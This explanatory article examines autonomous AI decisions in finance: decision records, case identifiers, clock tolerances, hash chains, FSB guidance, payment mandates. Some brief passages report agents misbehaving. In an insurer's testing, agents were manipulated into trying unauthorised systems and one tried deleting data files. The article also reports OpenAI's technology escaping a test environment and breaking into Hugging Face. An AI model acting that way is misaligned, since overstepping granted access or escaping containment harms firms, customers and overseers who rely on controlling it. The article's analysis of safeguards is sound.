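# When AI systems carry out financial decisions themselves: reconstructing each decision, checking for fairness and stopping a faulty model

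## From advice to action: financial decisions that software carries out itself

For decades, financial firms have used software to help people make decisions. A credit score informs a loan officer, and a risk model informs a trader. In a growing number of places, software now places the order, blocks the payment, refuses the loan or pays the merchant itself, and a person learns of it afterwards, if at all. An autonomous decision is one that software both makes and carries out, with no person approving that case. People still choose the model, set its limits and answer for the results. But without case-by-case approval, no person witnesses each decision, and human review no longer limits how fast mistakes accumulate.

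For many years, trading algorithms have sent orders to exchanges and card-payment systems have declined suspicious transactions without a person approving each decision. A newer kind of system is the AI agent, which uses a language model to plan steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools. Banks, regulators and legislators are now working out what duties a firm has to its customers and supervisors when either kind of system acts alone.

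### Four decisions, with and without a person

A trading algorithm that forecasts a rise in a share's price can show the forecast to a trader, who decides whether to buy, or it can send the order itself, possibly thousands of times an hour. The exchange matches each of these orders within a fraction of a second, and a matched trade is a contract with somebody else. A firm that notices its mistake a minute later usually has to make an opposite trade at whatever price the market then offers.

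A fraud engine gives every payment a score for how much it resembles past fraud. An engine that only advises sends high-scoring payments to an analyst, while one that acts on its own refuses them while the customer is still trying to pay. The bank can lift a wrong block in minutes, but the customer may already have missed a rent deadline. If the engine lets a fraudulent payment through, the money can be impossible to recover.

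A credit engine estimates how likely an applicant is to default and compares the estimate with a cut-off. Some engines only advise an underwriter, who can overrule them, while others approve or refuse applications themselves and often set the interest rate too. Errors in these automated decisions are hard to notice, because a refused applicant sees only her own refusal and cannot tell whether the engine refuses people like her more often than others.

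Unlike the other three, which act for the firm, the AI agent that makes payments acts for the customer and has often been built by a third company. When the bank receives an instruction to pay from the agent, it has to judge whether its customer wanted that purchase. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants mainly use agents for recommendations, while people still make the payment. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are working to automate that last step, so that a customer could tell an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge and do nothing further.

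An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. A bank scores a million payments a day, and its fraud engine wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. A faulty update raises the share to 2%, or 20,000. If the engine only advises, a team that can review 2,000 cases a day falls behind on the first morning, and the backlog is a warning that something is wrong. If the engine acts, the same fault blocks 20,000 customers' payments, and the bank has no such warning until complaints pile up some hours later. Human review slowed the process, but it also exposed faults in the model as well as checking individual payments, and the bank may have been aware only of the checking.

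The two modes are harder to separate in practice than in the definition. An analyst who clears 400 flagged payments an hour (again an invented figure) has nine seconds for each. The analyst formally approves every payment, but the engine in effect makes the decision. A firm that counts its autonomous decisions by looking for missing approvals will therefore probably count too few.

### What older automation and language-model agents each make harder

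The simplest automation follows written rules, such as refusing any card payment above a certain amount from a country where the customer has never been. Anyone can read such a rule and work out what it did. Problems come from the speed at which the rules run and from how many there are. Several hundred rules written over fifteen years interact in ways that no one on the current staff planned.

Statistical models replace the written rule with a formula that a computer fits to past cases. For credit scoring, the June 2026 draft of the Financial Stability Board's (FSB's) *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) mentions decision trees and neural networks, which banks either build themselves or get from a supplier. (The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities.) Such a model has one fixed task, which is to turn a known list of inputs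 into a number. If the firm has kept the inputs and the model, it can normally reproduce the number. The reasons for the number are harder to recover because they depend on many variables acting together. Fairness is also harder to check, because a model that never receives an applicant's ethnicity can still pick up something close to it from a postcode or a shopping pattern.

Agents no longer have a fixed job. The FSB defines agentic AI as autonomous systems capable of "planning, reasoning, and executing complex high-level goals" independently. A customer's agent told to buy a cheap flight may search three sites, read a page, change its plan, sign up for a discount and then pay. Each step depends on what the agent found in the previous one, and no designer set the sequence in advance. To learn why the agent paid, an investigator needs a record of every step, including the web page as it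 was when the agent read it.

Agents are also harder to keep inside their permissions. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) relates a case from the FSB's final guidance, in which a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could be manipulated into trying to reach systems they were not authorized to enter. One agent tried to delete data files. These were attempts in a test rather than actual losses, so the case does not show how often such failures occur. It shows a type of failure that a credit-scoring formula cannot have, because a formula does not use tools.

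An agent can also change without anyone retraining it. According to the final guidance, as quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), an agent's actions and capabilities can shift over time, especially when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. This is awkward for a firm used to testing a statistical model, approving that version and watching for drift in the data. If somebody connects an approved agent to another payment system, the firm has in effect deployed a new agent, even though the underlying model is identical.

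Older systems are not necessarily safer. A rule-based order router can lose money as fast as any agent, and faster than most, because it acts in microseconds while a language model takes seconds to plan the same action.

### How far autonomy has gone

For some time the best-known figures came from a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It found that 55% of AI uses in UK finance involved some automated decision-making and that only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures predate most of the current interest in agents and are now out of date.

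TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports on a newer survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. In it, 52% of financial-sector respondents described active adoption of agentic AI: 29% were running pilots, and 23% were scaling it up or transforming their business with it. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier 2%, because the British survey counted uses of AI and asked how much each decided alone, while the Cambridge survey counted respondents who have agents anywhere, even if an agent only drafts meeting notes for a compliance officer. The 52% therefore shows that adoption is under way, but not how many of the agents may move money.

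The limited evidence on that narrower point suggests that firms are cautious where the stakes are high. According to the FSB, banks are quickly building conventional AI into credit risk, fraud detection and internal controls, but have been slower to use it for core financial decisions in the front office, partly because they cannot explain the results well enough. Insurers are gradually replacing or supplementing older underwriting and claims rules with AI-driven systems. The large systematic trading firms adopted machine learning early, but the FSB has found little evidence of fully autonomous trading with generative AI, which produces text and other new content. Breeden similarly said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she added that this could change quickly.

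In one of the FSB's cases, a bank's fraud agent proposes new detection rules and people approve them. The language model only advises, but once a rule is live, an ordinary engine can apply it to many payments without further approval. People therefore approve rules rather than individual payment decisions, and a reviewer who approves a bad rule without careful checking has authorised every wrong block that follows from it. This will probably be the most common arrangement for some time, and it means that counting "AI agents with authority to act" understates the influence that language models' suggestions already have.

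### Three demands, and who makes them

Once no person approves each decision, a firm must be able to reconstruct any decision, test its decisions as a whole for fairness, and stop a faulty model before the harm grows large. These demands come from different people, which helps explain why firms often meet one and neglect another.

Reconstruction means working out afterwards what a decision was based on, who or what made it, and why it had that outcome. Customers need it to complain, and US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the reasons. Large banks also want it for their own protection. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase argued that firms should be able to trace actions to the agent that took them and distinguish them from those of people or traditional software. It suggested giving agents individual identifiers and called attribution the foundation of its other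 preventive controls. If an agent logs in with an employee's credentials, the log records the employee as the user, so investigators would initially suspect the wrong party.

Fairness requirements come mainly from anti-discrimination and consumer law, and from the agencies and courts that apply it. Bodies concerned with financial stability put less weight on fairness. It is not among the FSB's twelve headings, though a firm might well consider it under data governance or performance. A reviewer who sees one application at a time is, like the refused applicant, poorly placed to detect unequal treatment of groups, which only becomes visible across thousands of decisions. Removing the reviewer therefore weakens fairness checks less than one might expect. But automation can spread bias further, because a biased system affects every applicant the lender has rather than only those one underwriter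 handles.

Market regulators have pressed longest for the ability to stop automated systems. Securities rules in the European Union already require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Breeden raised the idea of an equivalent for the whole market. In her account, the concern has widened from whether each firm can use its models well to include whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do together. If many agents respond alike to the same trigger, they could amplify a fall in prices even though each one is working as designed.

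### The FSB's guidance, from June to October 2026

The closest thing to a common international text on this subject is the FSB's draft of 10 June 2026, which was open for comment until 22 July. The draft is addressed to firms, while the FSB's earlier assessments of AI, in 2017 and November 2024, were for authorities. *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, a press release reproduced by Mondo Visione, reports the 2024 conclusion that existing policy frameworks dealt with many of the weaknesses but that more work might be needed.

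The draft sets out twelve practices. Four concern the organisation as a whole, including the board's responsibility and the maintenance of documentation. The other eight cover the life of an AI system, from the first risk assessment through data, explainability, performance and human oversight to cyber security and the management of outside suppliers. The practices have little legal force. The FSB calls them a "menu", says they are not an international standard, and tells smaller firms and those with lower-risk uses to adopt only what is relevant. But it also "strongly" encourages boards and senior managers to refer to them. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with local law.

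The draft was already fairly specific about agents. According to TechCentral, it warned that agents might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly, and it proposed limits on what agents may do, with human approval for high-risk actions. It also suggested that firms consider adapting their personnel controls to agents, treating them as "synthetic employees".

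The FSB published the final text on 15 October, and it remains voluntary. According to DIGIT, the FSB added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risk after the consultation. The board says it deliberately strengthened its recommendations on agents, citing the comments it had received, the growing interest of financial institutions and the distinct risks of the technology. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set risk-based triggers for seeking a person's approval. In a widely reported incident in the months between the consultation and the final text, OpenAI's technology escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

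The guidance no longer refers to "synthetic employees" and instead asks firms to recognise that "AI agents do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to CNA, the deleted passage told firms that they should treat AI as synthetic employees, whereas TechCentral reported in June that this was an option. The deletion seems right either way. An agent, like a new employee, needs an identity, a list of systems it may enter and somebody responsible for it. But personnel controls also rely on things that an agent lacks. An employee who receives an absurd instruction will often query it, because she knows what the instruction is for. She also fears dismissal. Her abilities stay roughly the same from day to day, whereas an agent's may change when someone gives it a new tool. A firm that followed the analogy might have appraised its agents only once a year and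 missed such changes.

### Whether rules written for any technology are enough

Most financial regulation is technology-neutral. It sets the outcome a firm must deliver, whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or a neural network delivers it. People disagree about whether this approach still works, and in Britain the disagreement has become public.

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the country's financial authorities, accused the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury of a wait-and-see approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It wanted the FCA to explain how existing consumer rules apply to AI, and it called for stress tests built around AI. The regulators have replied that they have not been idle and that the existing rules do cover AI. Breeden points to a letter of 1 April in which the Bank described its programme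 of work to the committee.

In her June speech, she nevertheless conceded much of the critics' case. She said the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that relying on a human in the loop for everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. She concluded that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements may be needed, but did not propose new rules. The Bank and the FCA are exploring the matter with a consortium of outside experts, and the Treasury plans to consult on how payments regulation should adapt to agents.

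By contrast, the Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks and other capital-market firms, asked the FSB on 21 July to keep its approach principles-based and technology-neutral (GFMA, 2026). It opposed turning the practices, or the case studies that illustrate them, into prescriptive rules. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but the history of the guidance gives its position some support. The "synthetic employees" passage lasted about four months. Had it been binding, firms would have spent those months building personnel procedures for software based on a comparison that its own sponsor then dropped.

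Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sees the opposite danger. If firms that profit from moving fast can choose from a menu of practices, the menu may become a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing". The group reads history as showing that voluntary principles mostly bind those who were already willing. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggests that the difference between voluntary and mandatory practices may be less stark, since supervisors can come to use even non-mandatory ones as a yardstick. If they do, which would depend on each national supervisor, GFMA has reason to worry about the wording of a "voluntary" text, and Better Markets has somewhat less reason to fear that the text will have no effect.

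Much of the disagreement fades once one looks at what each rule assumes. Rules that specify an outcome still work fairly well when agents make the decisions. A lender must not discriminate, for example, whatever kind of system refuses the applicant. Rules that assume a person acts at a certain point work less well. Applying payment law means determining whether the customer authorised the payment, which was manageable when authorising meant typing a code for one purchase. Breeden's questions about agentic payments raise the same problem. She asks how a user gives consent that covers many transactions, and who bears the loss when an agent pays in error or through fraud. Neutral wording does not settle either question, and a firm cannot safely invent its own answer, because the merchant and the customer's bank have to accept it too. The critics therefore have the better argument, at least for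 payments. The case for new rules is weaker in credit, where firms mainly need guidance on how to comply with the existing ones.

The European Union has gone further than either British camp and regulates AI by its use. Its AI Act treats systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It expressly excludes fraud detection from the credit category and does not list trading algorithms. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these credit and insurance systems to 2 December 2027.

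## What has to be recorded about each decision

The EU AI Act does not class fraud detection as high-risk, so a European bank whose fraud engine blocks a payment has no duty under the high-risk rules to log how it happened. The customer will still ask why her rent was not paid. To answer her, the bank needs a decision record, which contains the stored inputs, versions, steps, authority and outcome of a single decision. Ordinary system logs may not explain the decision, because engineers write them to find bugs.

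### One blocked payment, field by field

In this invented example, a tenant tries to send £1,150 to a new landlord on a Friday morning. A statistical model gives the payment a fraud score of 0.81. The bank lets anything under 0.60 through and blocks anything over 0.95. Payments in between go to an AI agent, which has a few seconds to investigate. The agent checks the payee's name and the customer's device, and the model scores the payment again with those results. The new score of 0.88 is above the agent's limit of 0.85, so the agent blocks the payment. The tenant complains, and at lunchtime an employee releases the money.

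| Field | Content in the invented case | What an investigator can settle with it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | One random code, identical in every system | Which log entries belong together |
| Inputs as received | £1,150; payee account opened three days ago; earlier payments to this payee: 0 | What information the engine had at 10:02 |
| Model and configuration | Scoring model 14.2; settings of 3 March with limits 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 | Which software and which limits applied |
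| Prompt and retrieved documents | The agent's full instructions; version 7 of the bank's guide to rental scams | What text the agent worked from |
| Tool calls and replies | Name check: partial match. Device lookup: new phone | What the agent looked up, and what came back |
| Score and threshold | 0.81, then 0.88 against a limit of 0.85 | How close the case was |
| Authority | The agent's own identity; permission to block payments up to £5,000; the manager who granted it | Who allowed software to do this |
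| Action | Block command at 10:02:14; confirmation from the payment system | Whether the block took effect |
| Outcome | Complaint at 11:40; release at 13:05; marked as a wrong block | Whether the decision was right |

The record has to hold the input values themselves rather than a pointer to where they are stored, because those values can change. At 10:02 the tenant had made no earlier payments to this payee, but by 13:05 she had made one. An investigator who looks the number up in the live database on Monday therefore gets a different value from the one the engine used. The record also has to mark any value the software substituted for a missing one. If the device service had timed out and the software had filled in "new phone" by default, the score would look the same, but the explanation for it would be quite different.

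The configuration needs its own version number because somebody can change a limit from 0.90 to 0.85 without touching the model. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which Britain kept after leaving the EU, already requires algorithmic trading firms to record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. With such a register, each decision record needs only the version number.

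An agent's decisions depend on the documents it retrieves as much as on its software. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept imposing it while the new policy text waited for a person to sign it off. Internal auditors noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. After the fix, the system recorded the document's identifier, version and retrieval time for every policy lookup. With those records, a firm can list the customers affected by an outdated rule instead of guessing from dates.

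Replies from outside services also belong in the record in full, since the same name check may give another answer tomorrow. The design in the paper writes one entry before each tool call and another after it, so that a crash in between leaves a visible half-pair. A bank may want to keep the agent's written reasons too. It should file them as one more output of the system, because a fluent explanation is not evidence of how the score came out at 0.88. (Whether the bank could run the whole decision again from the record is a separate problem.)

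In most firms today, the authority field would probably be the least complete. It has to identify the agent, which JPMorgan Chase's proposal to give each agent its own identifier would cover, and the permission the agent was using. Guda and colleagues report that their agents at first ran on general service accounts with far wider access than any single task needed, and that access reviews found permissions nobody could justify. A log from that period could show that an agent had made a call, but not that anyone had meant to give it the access to do so. When a customer's own agent starts the payment, the field also has to include the customer's mandate, the signed and limited permission under which the agent pays.

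Staff fill in the last field later. They should add the complaint and the release as new entries and leave the original entries unchanged, because a record edited after a complaint is worth very little as evidence in a dispute.

### One identifier across many systems

No single system holds all of this. The model writes to one log and the agent platform writes to another. An outside company may run the name check, and the complaint is stored in the call centre's software.

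When auditors first examined the identity-checking system, every tool kept logs that were adequate for debugging, but none of the logs included the case number under which the institution filed the application. An auditor therefore could not trace a refusal to the lookups behind it. The engineers then made the case number a compulsory part of every tool call and stored it with every reply. According to the paper, internal auditors could then follow any case forwards from its opening to the recommendation, or backwards from a refusal to the policy text behind it.

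The bank has to create a new code for each payment attempt to tell attempts apart in the logs. Matching log entries by account number, amount and time can mix up two attempts. A tenant whose payment fails will very likely try again within seconds, with the same payee and amount, and the two attempts then look alike in every log.

The change took a lot of work because every existing tool had to be modified to accept and pass on the new field, and then retested. Guda and colleagues conclude that the design of an agent's tools determines whether a firm can audit the agent, and that the firm cannot add this ability later through the logging system. This seems right for any tool that calls other tools, because if one tool in the chain drops the code, the investigator cannot trace anything beyond it.

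Each entry in their design also gets a running number within its case, so anyone who finds entries 1, 2, 3 and 5 knows to look for number 4. The numbering does not catch an event that is logged under the wrong case or never reaches the log. The log is indexed by case number, so the work of reconstructing a decision grows with the number of entries in that case, perhaps a few dozen, and not with the size of the whole log, which may hold years of traffic.

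In this design, the software also tries to rebuild the full record from the case number alone before a decision becomes final. If anything is missing, it sends the case to a person. This causes almost no difficulty for an identity check that may take a day. Payments are harder, because the bank has to decide in advance whether to hold the money while the record is incomplete, which annoys honest customers, or release it, possibly to a fraudster.

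The paper contains a proof that this final check passes exactly when five conditions hold: every step carries the case number, the agent used only permitted tools, every policy was current, the model received only redacted data, and the basis of the decision can be rebuilt. The proof is sound, but its result depends heavily on its assumptions. All tool calls must pass through the controlled route, the log must contain every field that the check tests, the permission and redaction checks must themselves be correct, the redaction software must run where the data may lawfully be, and nobody may be able to alter the log. The paper lists all these assumptions and identifies a direct call that bypasses the controlled route as the main practical danger. It also acknowledges that a complete record can document a wrong decision.

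The reported results are best treated as one team's experience. The account comes from the practitioners who built the system, at a single institution they do not name. The claims about auditability rest on internal audits and reviews whose records are confidential, and the published code runs on synthetic data and is not the production system. The paper is also inconsistent about its most interesting failure, in which an old policy stayed in use. It describes the human sign-off step as the cause in one place and as the remedy in another. The case identifier is sound, though, and simple enough for a reader to judge on its merits.

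Even before the institution introduced AI agents, it could reconstruct only some refusals. Human reviewers worked across several systems and left unstructured notes.

### Which event came first

While the tenant's payment is pending, her banking app asks whether she knows the payee, and she taps "yes". The app's server timestamps the tap 10:02:14.310. The fraud engine's block is timestamped 10:02:14.350, 40 milliseconds later, so the bank appears to have blocked the payment after she confirmed it.

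That depends on the clocks. If a clock may be wrong by up to *e* in either direction, an event that it stamps *s* really happened somewhere between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*. Event A certainly came before event B only if the latest possible time for A is earlier than the earliest possible time for B:

*s*(A) + *e* < *s*(B) − *e*, which means *s*(B) − *s*(A) > 2*e*.

If two clocks may each be off by up to *e*, their timestamps establish which of two events came first only when they differ by more than 2*e*. For example, if the clocks on the app server and the fraud engine may each be off by 50 milliseconds, the timestamps must differ by more than 100 milliseconds.

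FINRA, the industry body that supervises American broker-dealers, requires them in *6820. Clock Synchronization* to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the US standards institute's atomic clock, or within one second for events that people record by hand. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) set the limit for high-frequency algorithmic trading at 100 microseconds from universal time, which is 500 times tighter, and also allow one second for trades agreed by voice. According to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ*, this text is now Regulation 2025/1155, and its clock rules have applied since 2 March 2026. Neither regime covers a retail bank's payment systems, so the 50 milliseconds in the tenant's case is borrowed from the FINRA rule.

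| Rule | Largest clock error (*e*) | Gap needed to order two events (2*e*) | Orders inside that gap at 5,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | 200 microseconds | 1 |
| US broker-dealers, automated events | 50 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 500 |
| Either, trades by hand or voice | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10,000 |

The rate of 5,000 is illustrative but realistic. The main text of the same law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), says that a venue can receive up to several thousand orders a second when high-frequency traders are active. An investigator comparing two American brokers' records may therefore face hundreds of orders that could have arrived in any sequence. When FINRA proposed the 50-millisecond limit in *Regulatory Notice 14-47*, it called the limit the best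 option for watching fast trading, but accepted that firms would find it more burdensome than 100 or 200 milliseconds and asked for comments.

Finer timestamps don't solve the problem. European high-frequency firms must record times to a tenth of a microsecond, even though their clocks may be off by a thousand times that much. The extra digits only help to order events stamped by the same clock. Where in the system the timestamp is applied also matters. If a message waits in a queue before the software stamps it, the delay can exceed the permitted clock error, which is presumably why the European Commission requires firms to identify the exact point of stamping and show that it stays the same.

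References between entries are often a better guide to their order than the clock. A reply cannot come before its request, so the order of the two is known even if the clocks are wrong. In the tenant's case, if the inputs field does not include her confirmation, the engine decided without it, and the bank can tell her so. The bank still doesn't know whether her tap had already reached its systems when the block went out.

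### Whether anyone changed the record afterwards

A bank in a dispute with a customer holds the evidence and has a motive to improve it. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different string, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. To build the chain, the software computes for each new record

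*h*(*i*) = H(*h*(*i* − 1), record *i*),

so that each hash depends on the record and on the hash before it. Suppose the tenant's case is record 2 of 1,000, and an employee later changes the agent's limit in it from 0.85 to 0.90, perhaps to make the block look like a breach by the agent's supplier. Record 2 now gives a different *h*(2). That changes *h*(3), and so on up to *h*(1000). Anyone who holds the old value of *h*(1000) can recompute the chain and discover that something has changed.

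If the bank keeps the only copy of the old value, an employee with enough access can alter record 2, recompute the other 998 hashes in well under a second and replace the whole chain. The employee can also delete the last fifty records, and the shorter chain will still pass the check. So someone outside the employee's reach, such as an auditor, has to receive the latest hash at regular intervals. If the bank sends it every hour, only the records added since the last hash was sent can be changed without detection.

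Even then, the chain proves only that a record has not changed since the deposit. It can't show that the record was true when the software wrote it, or reveal an event that was never logged. Guda and colleagues assume a log that nobody can alter undetected, and state that their construction does not supply one.

The European Commission also requires trading firms to reconcile their electronic logs with those of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, each of which has its own copy of the trade. This probably catches more than a hash chain would, because a forger would have to persuade the other party to forge its records as well. A blocked payment leaves much less evidence elsewhere, because the money never left and the landlord's bank may have no record of it. Banks that block payments automatically therefore need hash chains more than trading firms do, although most of the detailed record-keeping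 rules are for trading firms.

### The crash of 2010 and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss before the close. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint account on 30 September, nearly five months later. They had no single record that followed an order from the broker to the exchange, so their staff had to collect data from many firms and trading venues and fit it together.

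The SEC responded with Rule 613, adopted in 2012, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build one database for the whole market. Regulators can use this database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, to follow an order from its arrival at a broker through every change and transfer to its execution or cancellation. FINRA requires each broker-dealer to report the details of every order and every reportable event to the database. The 50-millisecond clock tolerance also came from this project, when FINRA and the exchanges named it in 2014 as the right standard for the new system. Brokers only began reporting in 2020, a decade after the crash.

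The audit trail works like a case identifier for a whole national market, and it has the same limits. It records what happened to an order but not the inputs, model version or settings that led an algorithm to send it. After another crash, regulators could find out much faster who had sold what, but they would still have to ask each firm why.

Brokers have objected to the cost, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court set aside the SEC's approval of the funding formula, which had let the exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The more fundamental objection is about privacy. A database of nearly everyone's share trades is a tempting target for hackers, and critics also object to the government being able to look through the investments of people whom nobody suspects of anything. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report the names, addresses and birth years of most individual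 customers. The system can still link an investor's orders through a code, and a regulator with a reason to identify the investor can ask the broker. The change removed the most sensitive data but left regulators almost as able to reconstruct trades, which suggests that the system never needed the names.

### What the law already requires

Trading firms have the most detailed duties. Under the European Commission's regulation of 2017, a firm must be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order it has sent to a trading venue. According to the preamble, a firm needs this information to withdraw the right orders in an emergency. High-frequency firms must also fill in a long standard form immediately after sending each order and keep it for five years. One field holds a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, so the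 law has provided for decisions by software since these rules took effect in January 2018.

The same rules require surveillance systems that can replay order and transaction data afterwards to spot manipulation. These systems replay the orders as they reached the market, without running the algorithm again.

Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, American broker-dealers must keep records of customers' orders for three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The rule long required storage that nobody could overwrite, but since a 2022 amendment firms may instead use a system that tracks every alteration and can restore the original. Such a system serves a similar purpose to a hash chain.

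Under the AI Act, as Guda and colleagues set out, the provider of a high-risk system must build it to log events automatically throughout its life, and the firm that uses it must keep those logs for at least six months. Financial institutions must keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. Six months is short for credit. US lenders must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the result. A refused applicant may not suspect unfair treatment until more than six months later, and a European lender that deletes its logs after six months may have nothing left to show her or a court.

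Supervisors have said less about what an agent's record should contain. FINRA's annual oversight report for 2026, the first to treat AI agents as a separate subject, says firms should consider guardrails on agents' behaviour. It also holds firms responsible for decisions that generative AI influences. These annual reports create no new legal duties, so Guda and colleagues overstate the guardrails' status when they call them a requirement. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines that cover agents along with older kinds of AI and ask firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses. An inventory shows which agents exist but doesn't record their decisions. The American bank regulators' revised guidance on managing models, issued in April 2026, expressly excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and refers banks to their general risk management.

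No rule here explicitly requires a bank to keep an agent's prompt or the replies from its tools, but the duty arises indirectly. US credit law, for example, requires that the reasons a lender gives for a refusal accurately describe the factors it actually considered. If one of those factors came from an agent's lookup and the lender did not keep the reply, the lender cannot know whether its letter to the applicant is accurate.

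### Too much data, and too much to read

Keeping detailed records can conflict with European data protection law, which requires firms to limit personal data to what is necessary for a purpose and to delete it when that purpose has ended. A log of every prompt, document and reply creates a second copy of the customer's financial information, and sometimes a third at the company that runs the language model.

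Much of the conflict comes from logging more than the decision used. If the fraud model took twelve values from the tenant's account, the record only has to include those twelve, not the five years of transactions behind them. In the identity-checking system, software extracted only the necessary fields from each document, replaced identifying details with tokens and kept the key to the tokens inside the institution. The model never received the raw document, so the log of its inputs didn't contain it either. The drawback was that some unusual applications needed information outside the chosen fields, and those went to human reviewers.

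Removing a record from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a bank that will need to delete records can put only a hash of each one in the chain and keep the record itself elsewhere. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the record and the chain can still be verified. However, a bare hash can reveal data that has few possible values. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone who finds the hash of one can try them all in an instant. To prevent this, the software has to add a long random number to each record before hashing it, and the bank has to destroy that number along with the record.

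These methods cannot reconstruct a decision once the data has been deleted, so a firm has to decide how long to keep it. Keeping it longer helps the firm deal with late complaints, but also gives thieves more time to steal it. The AI Act allows for this risk by setting a six-month minimum that applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. About a year seems defensible for a blocked payment that the bank released the same day, while a refused mortgage justifies keeping the data much longer.

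The other complaint is that the records are too long to read in the time available. An agent's record may run to dozens of entries, some of them pages long, and an employee with a queue of complaints has a few minutes for each. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a prototype from an eight-week project with one Danish start-up. It logs each agent's decisions with a rationale and condenses a flagged transaction into a short case file. In the published sample, a new buyer's wallet and a seller's wallet have traded digital collectibles back and forth for a month at about $60 to $65 a time, below the level that triggers an identity check. The file flags possible sham trading and gives an overall risk score of 70.

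Anyone can read that in a minute, which is an advantage. But the sample gives the new-wallet alert a score of 10 without showing how it contributes to the total of 70, so a reader who doubts the total cannot check it. Each statement in a summary needs a reference to the numbered entry behind it. Where the two disagree, the entry has to prevail, because a language model may have made a mistake in the summary. The project did not test whether investigators make better decisions with such files.

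The rules produced 3,055,724 alerts from 816,227 transactions, nearly four for each. More records do not by themselves lead to more attention. Axelsen and colleagues cite official Danish figures for 2023, when firms filed over 80,000 reports of suspicious activity and fewer than half received any follow-up.

The bank needs a record of every decision, even though the objection is correct that no person will ever open most of them. It needed the tenant's record because she complained, and it could not have known beforehand that she would. It also needs the unread records for searches by machine. When the bank learns that version 7 of its guide to rental scams was wrong, it can search for every block that relied on version 7 and get the names of the other tenants, including those who never rang.

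## Proving who authorised an agent's payment

When a customer's own agent pays, the decision record has to include the customer's permission, which ordinary payment data does not contain. A card payment records an amount, a merchant, a time and some sign that the card details were correct. An entry for 95 dollars at a shoe shop on Tuesday at 14:10 would look the same whether the customer bought the shoes herself, her agent bought the pair she wanted, or the agent misunderstood her.

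A person who types a security code for one purchase shows both that she is the cardholder and that she wants this item at this price. When an agent pays, genuine card details do not show that the cardholder wanted the purchase, because the software can use them to buy something nobody asked for. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange information about what a consumer authorised an agent to do. EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip-card standards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents, which is meant to give merchants, issuers and networks access to that information.

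The main proposed remedy is a signed mandate with limits that software can check before any money moves.

### One purchase under Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 is still a pre-release and added support for purchases an agent makes while the customer is away. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its sign-in standards, now looks after the protocol. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing it.

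The protocol relies on digital signatures. Each signer has a private key, which it keeps to itself, and a public key, with which anybody can check that the signer approved this exact text. Take a customer who asks her agent for "running shoes under 100 dollars" and then goes to work. AP2's *Flow Examples* gives roughly this sequence:

1. The agent turns her request into limits. An "open" checkout mandate lists the acceptable shoes and shops, and an open payment mandate sets the budget and the cards the agent may use.
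2. A "trusted surface", which is a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, shows her these limits. She approves them with a fingerprint, say, and the software signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them.
3. The agent finds a pair, and the merchant signs a basket with the exact item, the price and the terms of sale.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates with its own key, one for the basket and one for the payment. A hash of the basket ties them together, so nobody can attach the payment to other goods.
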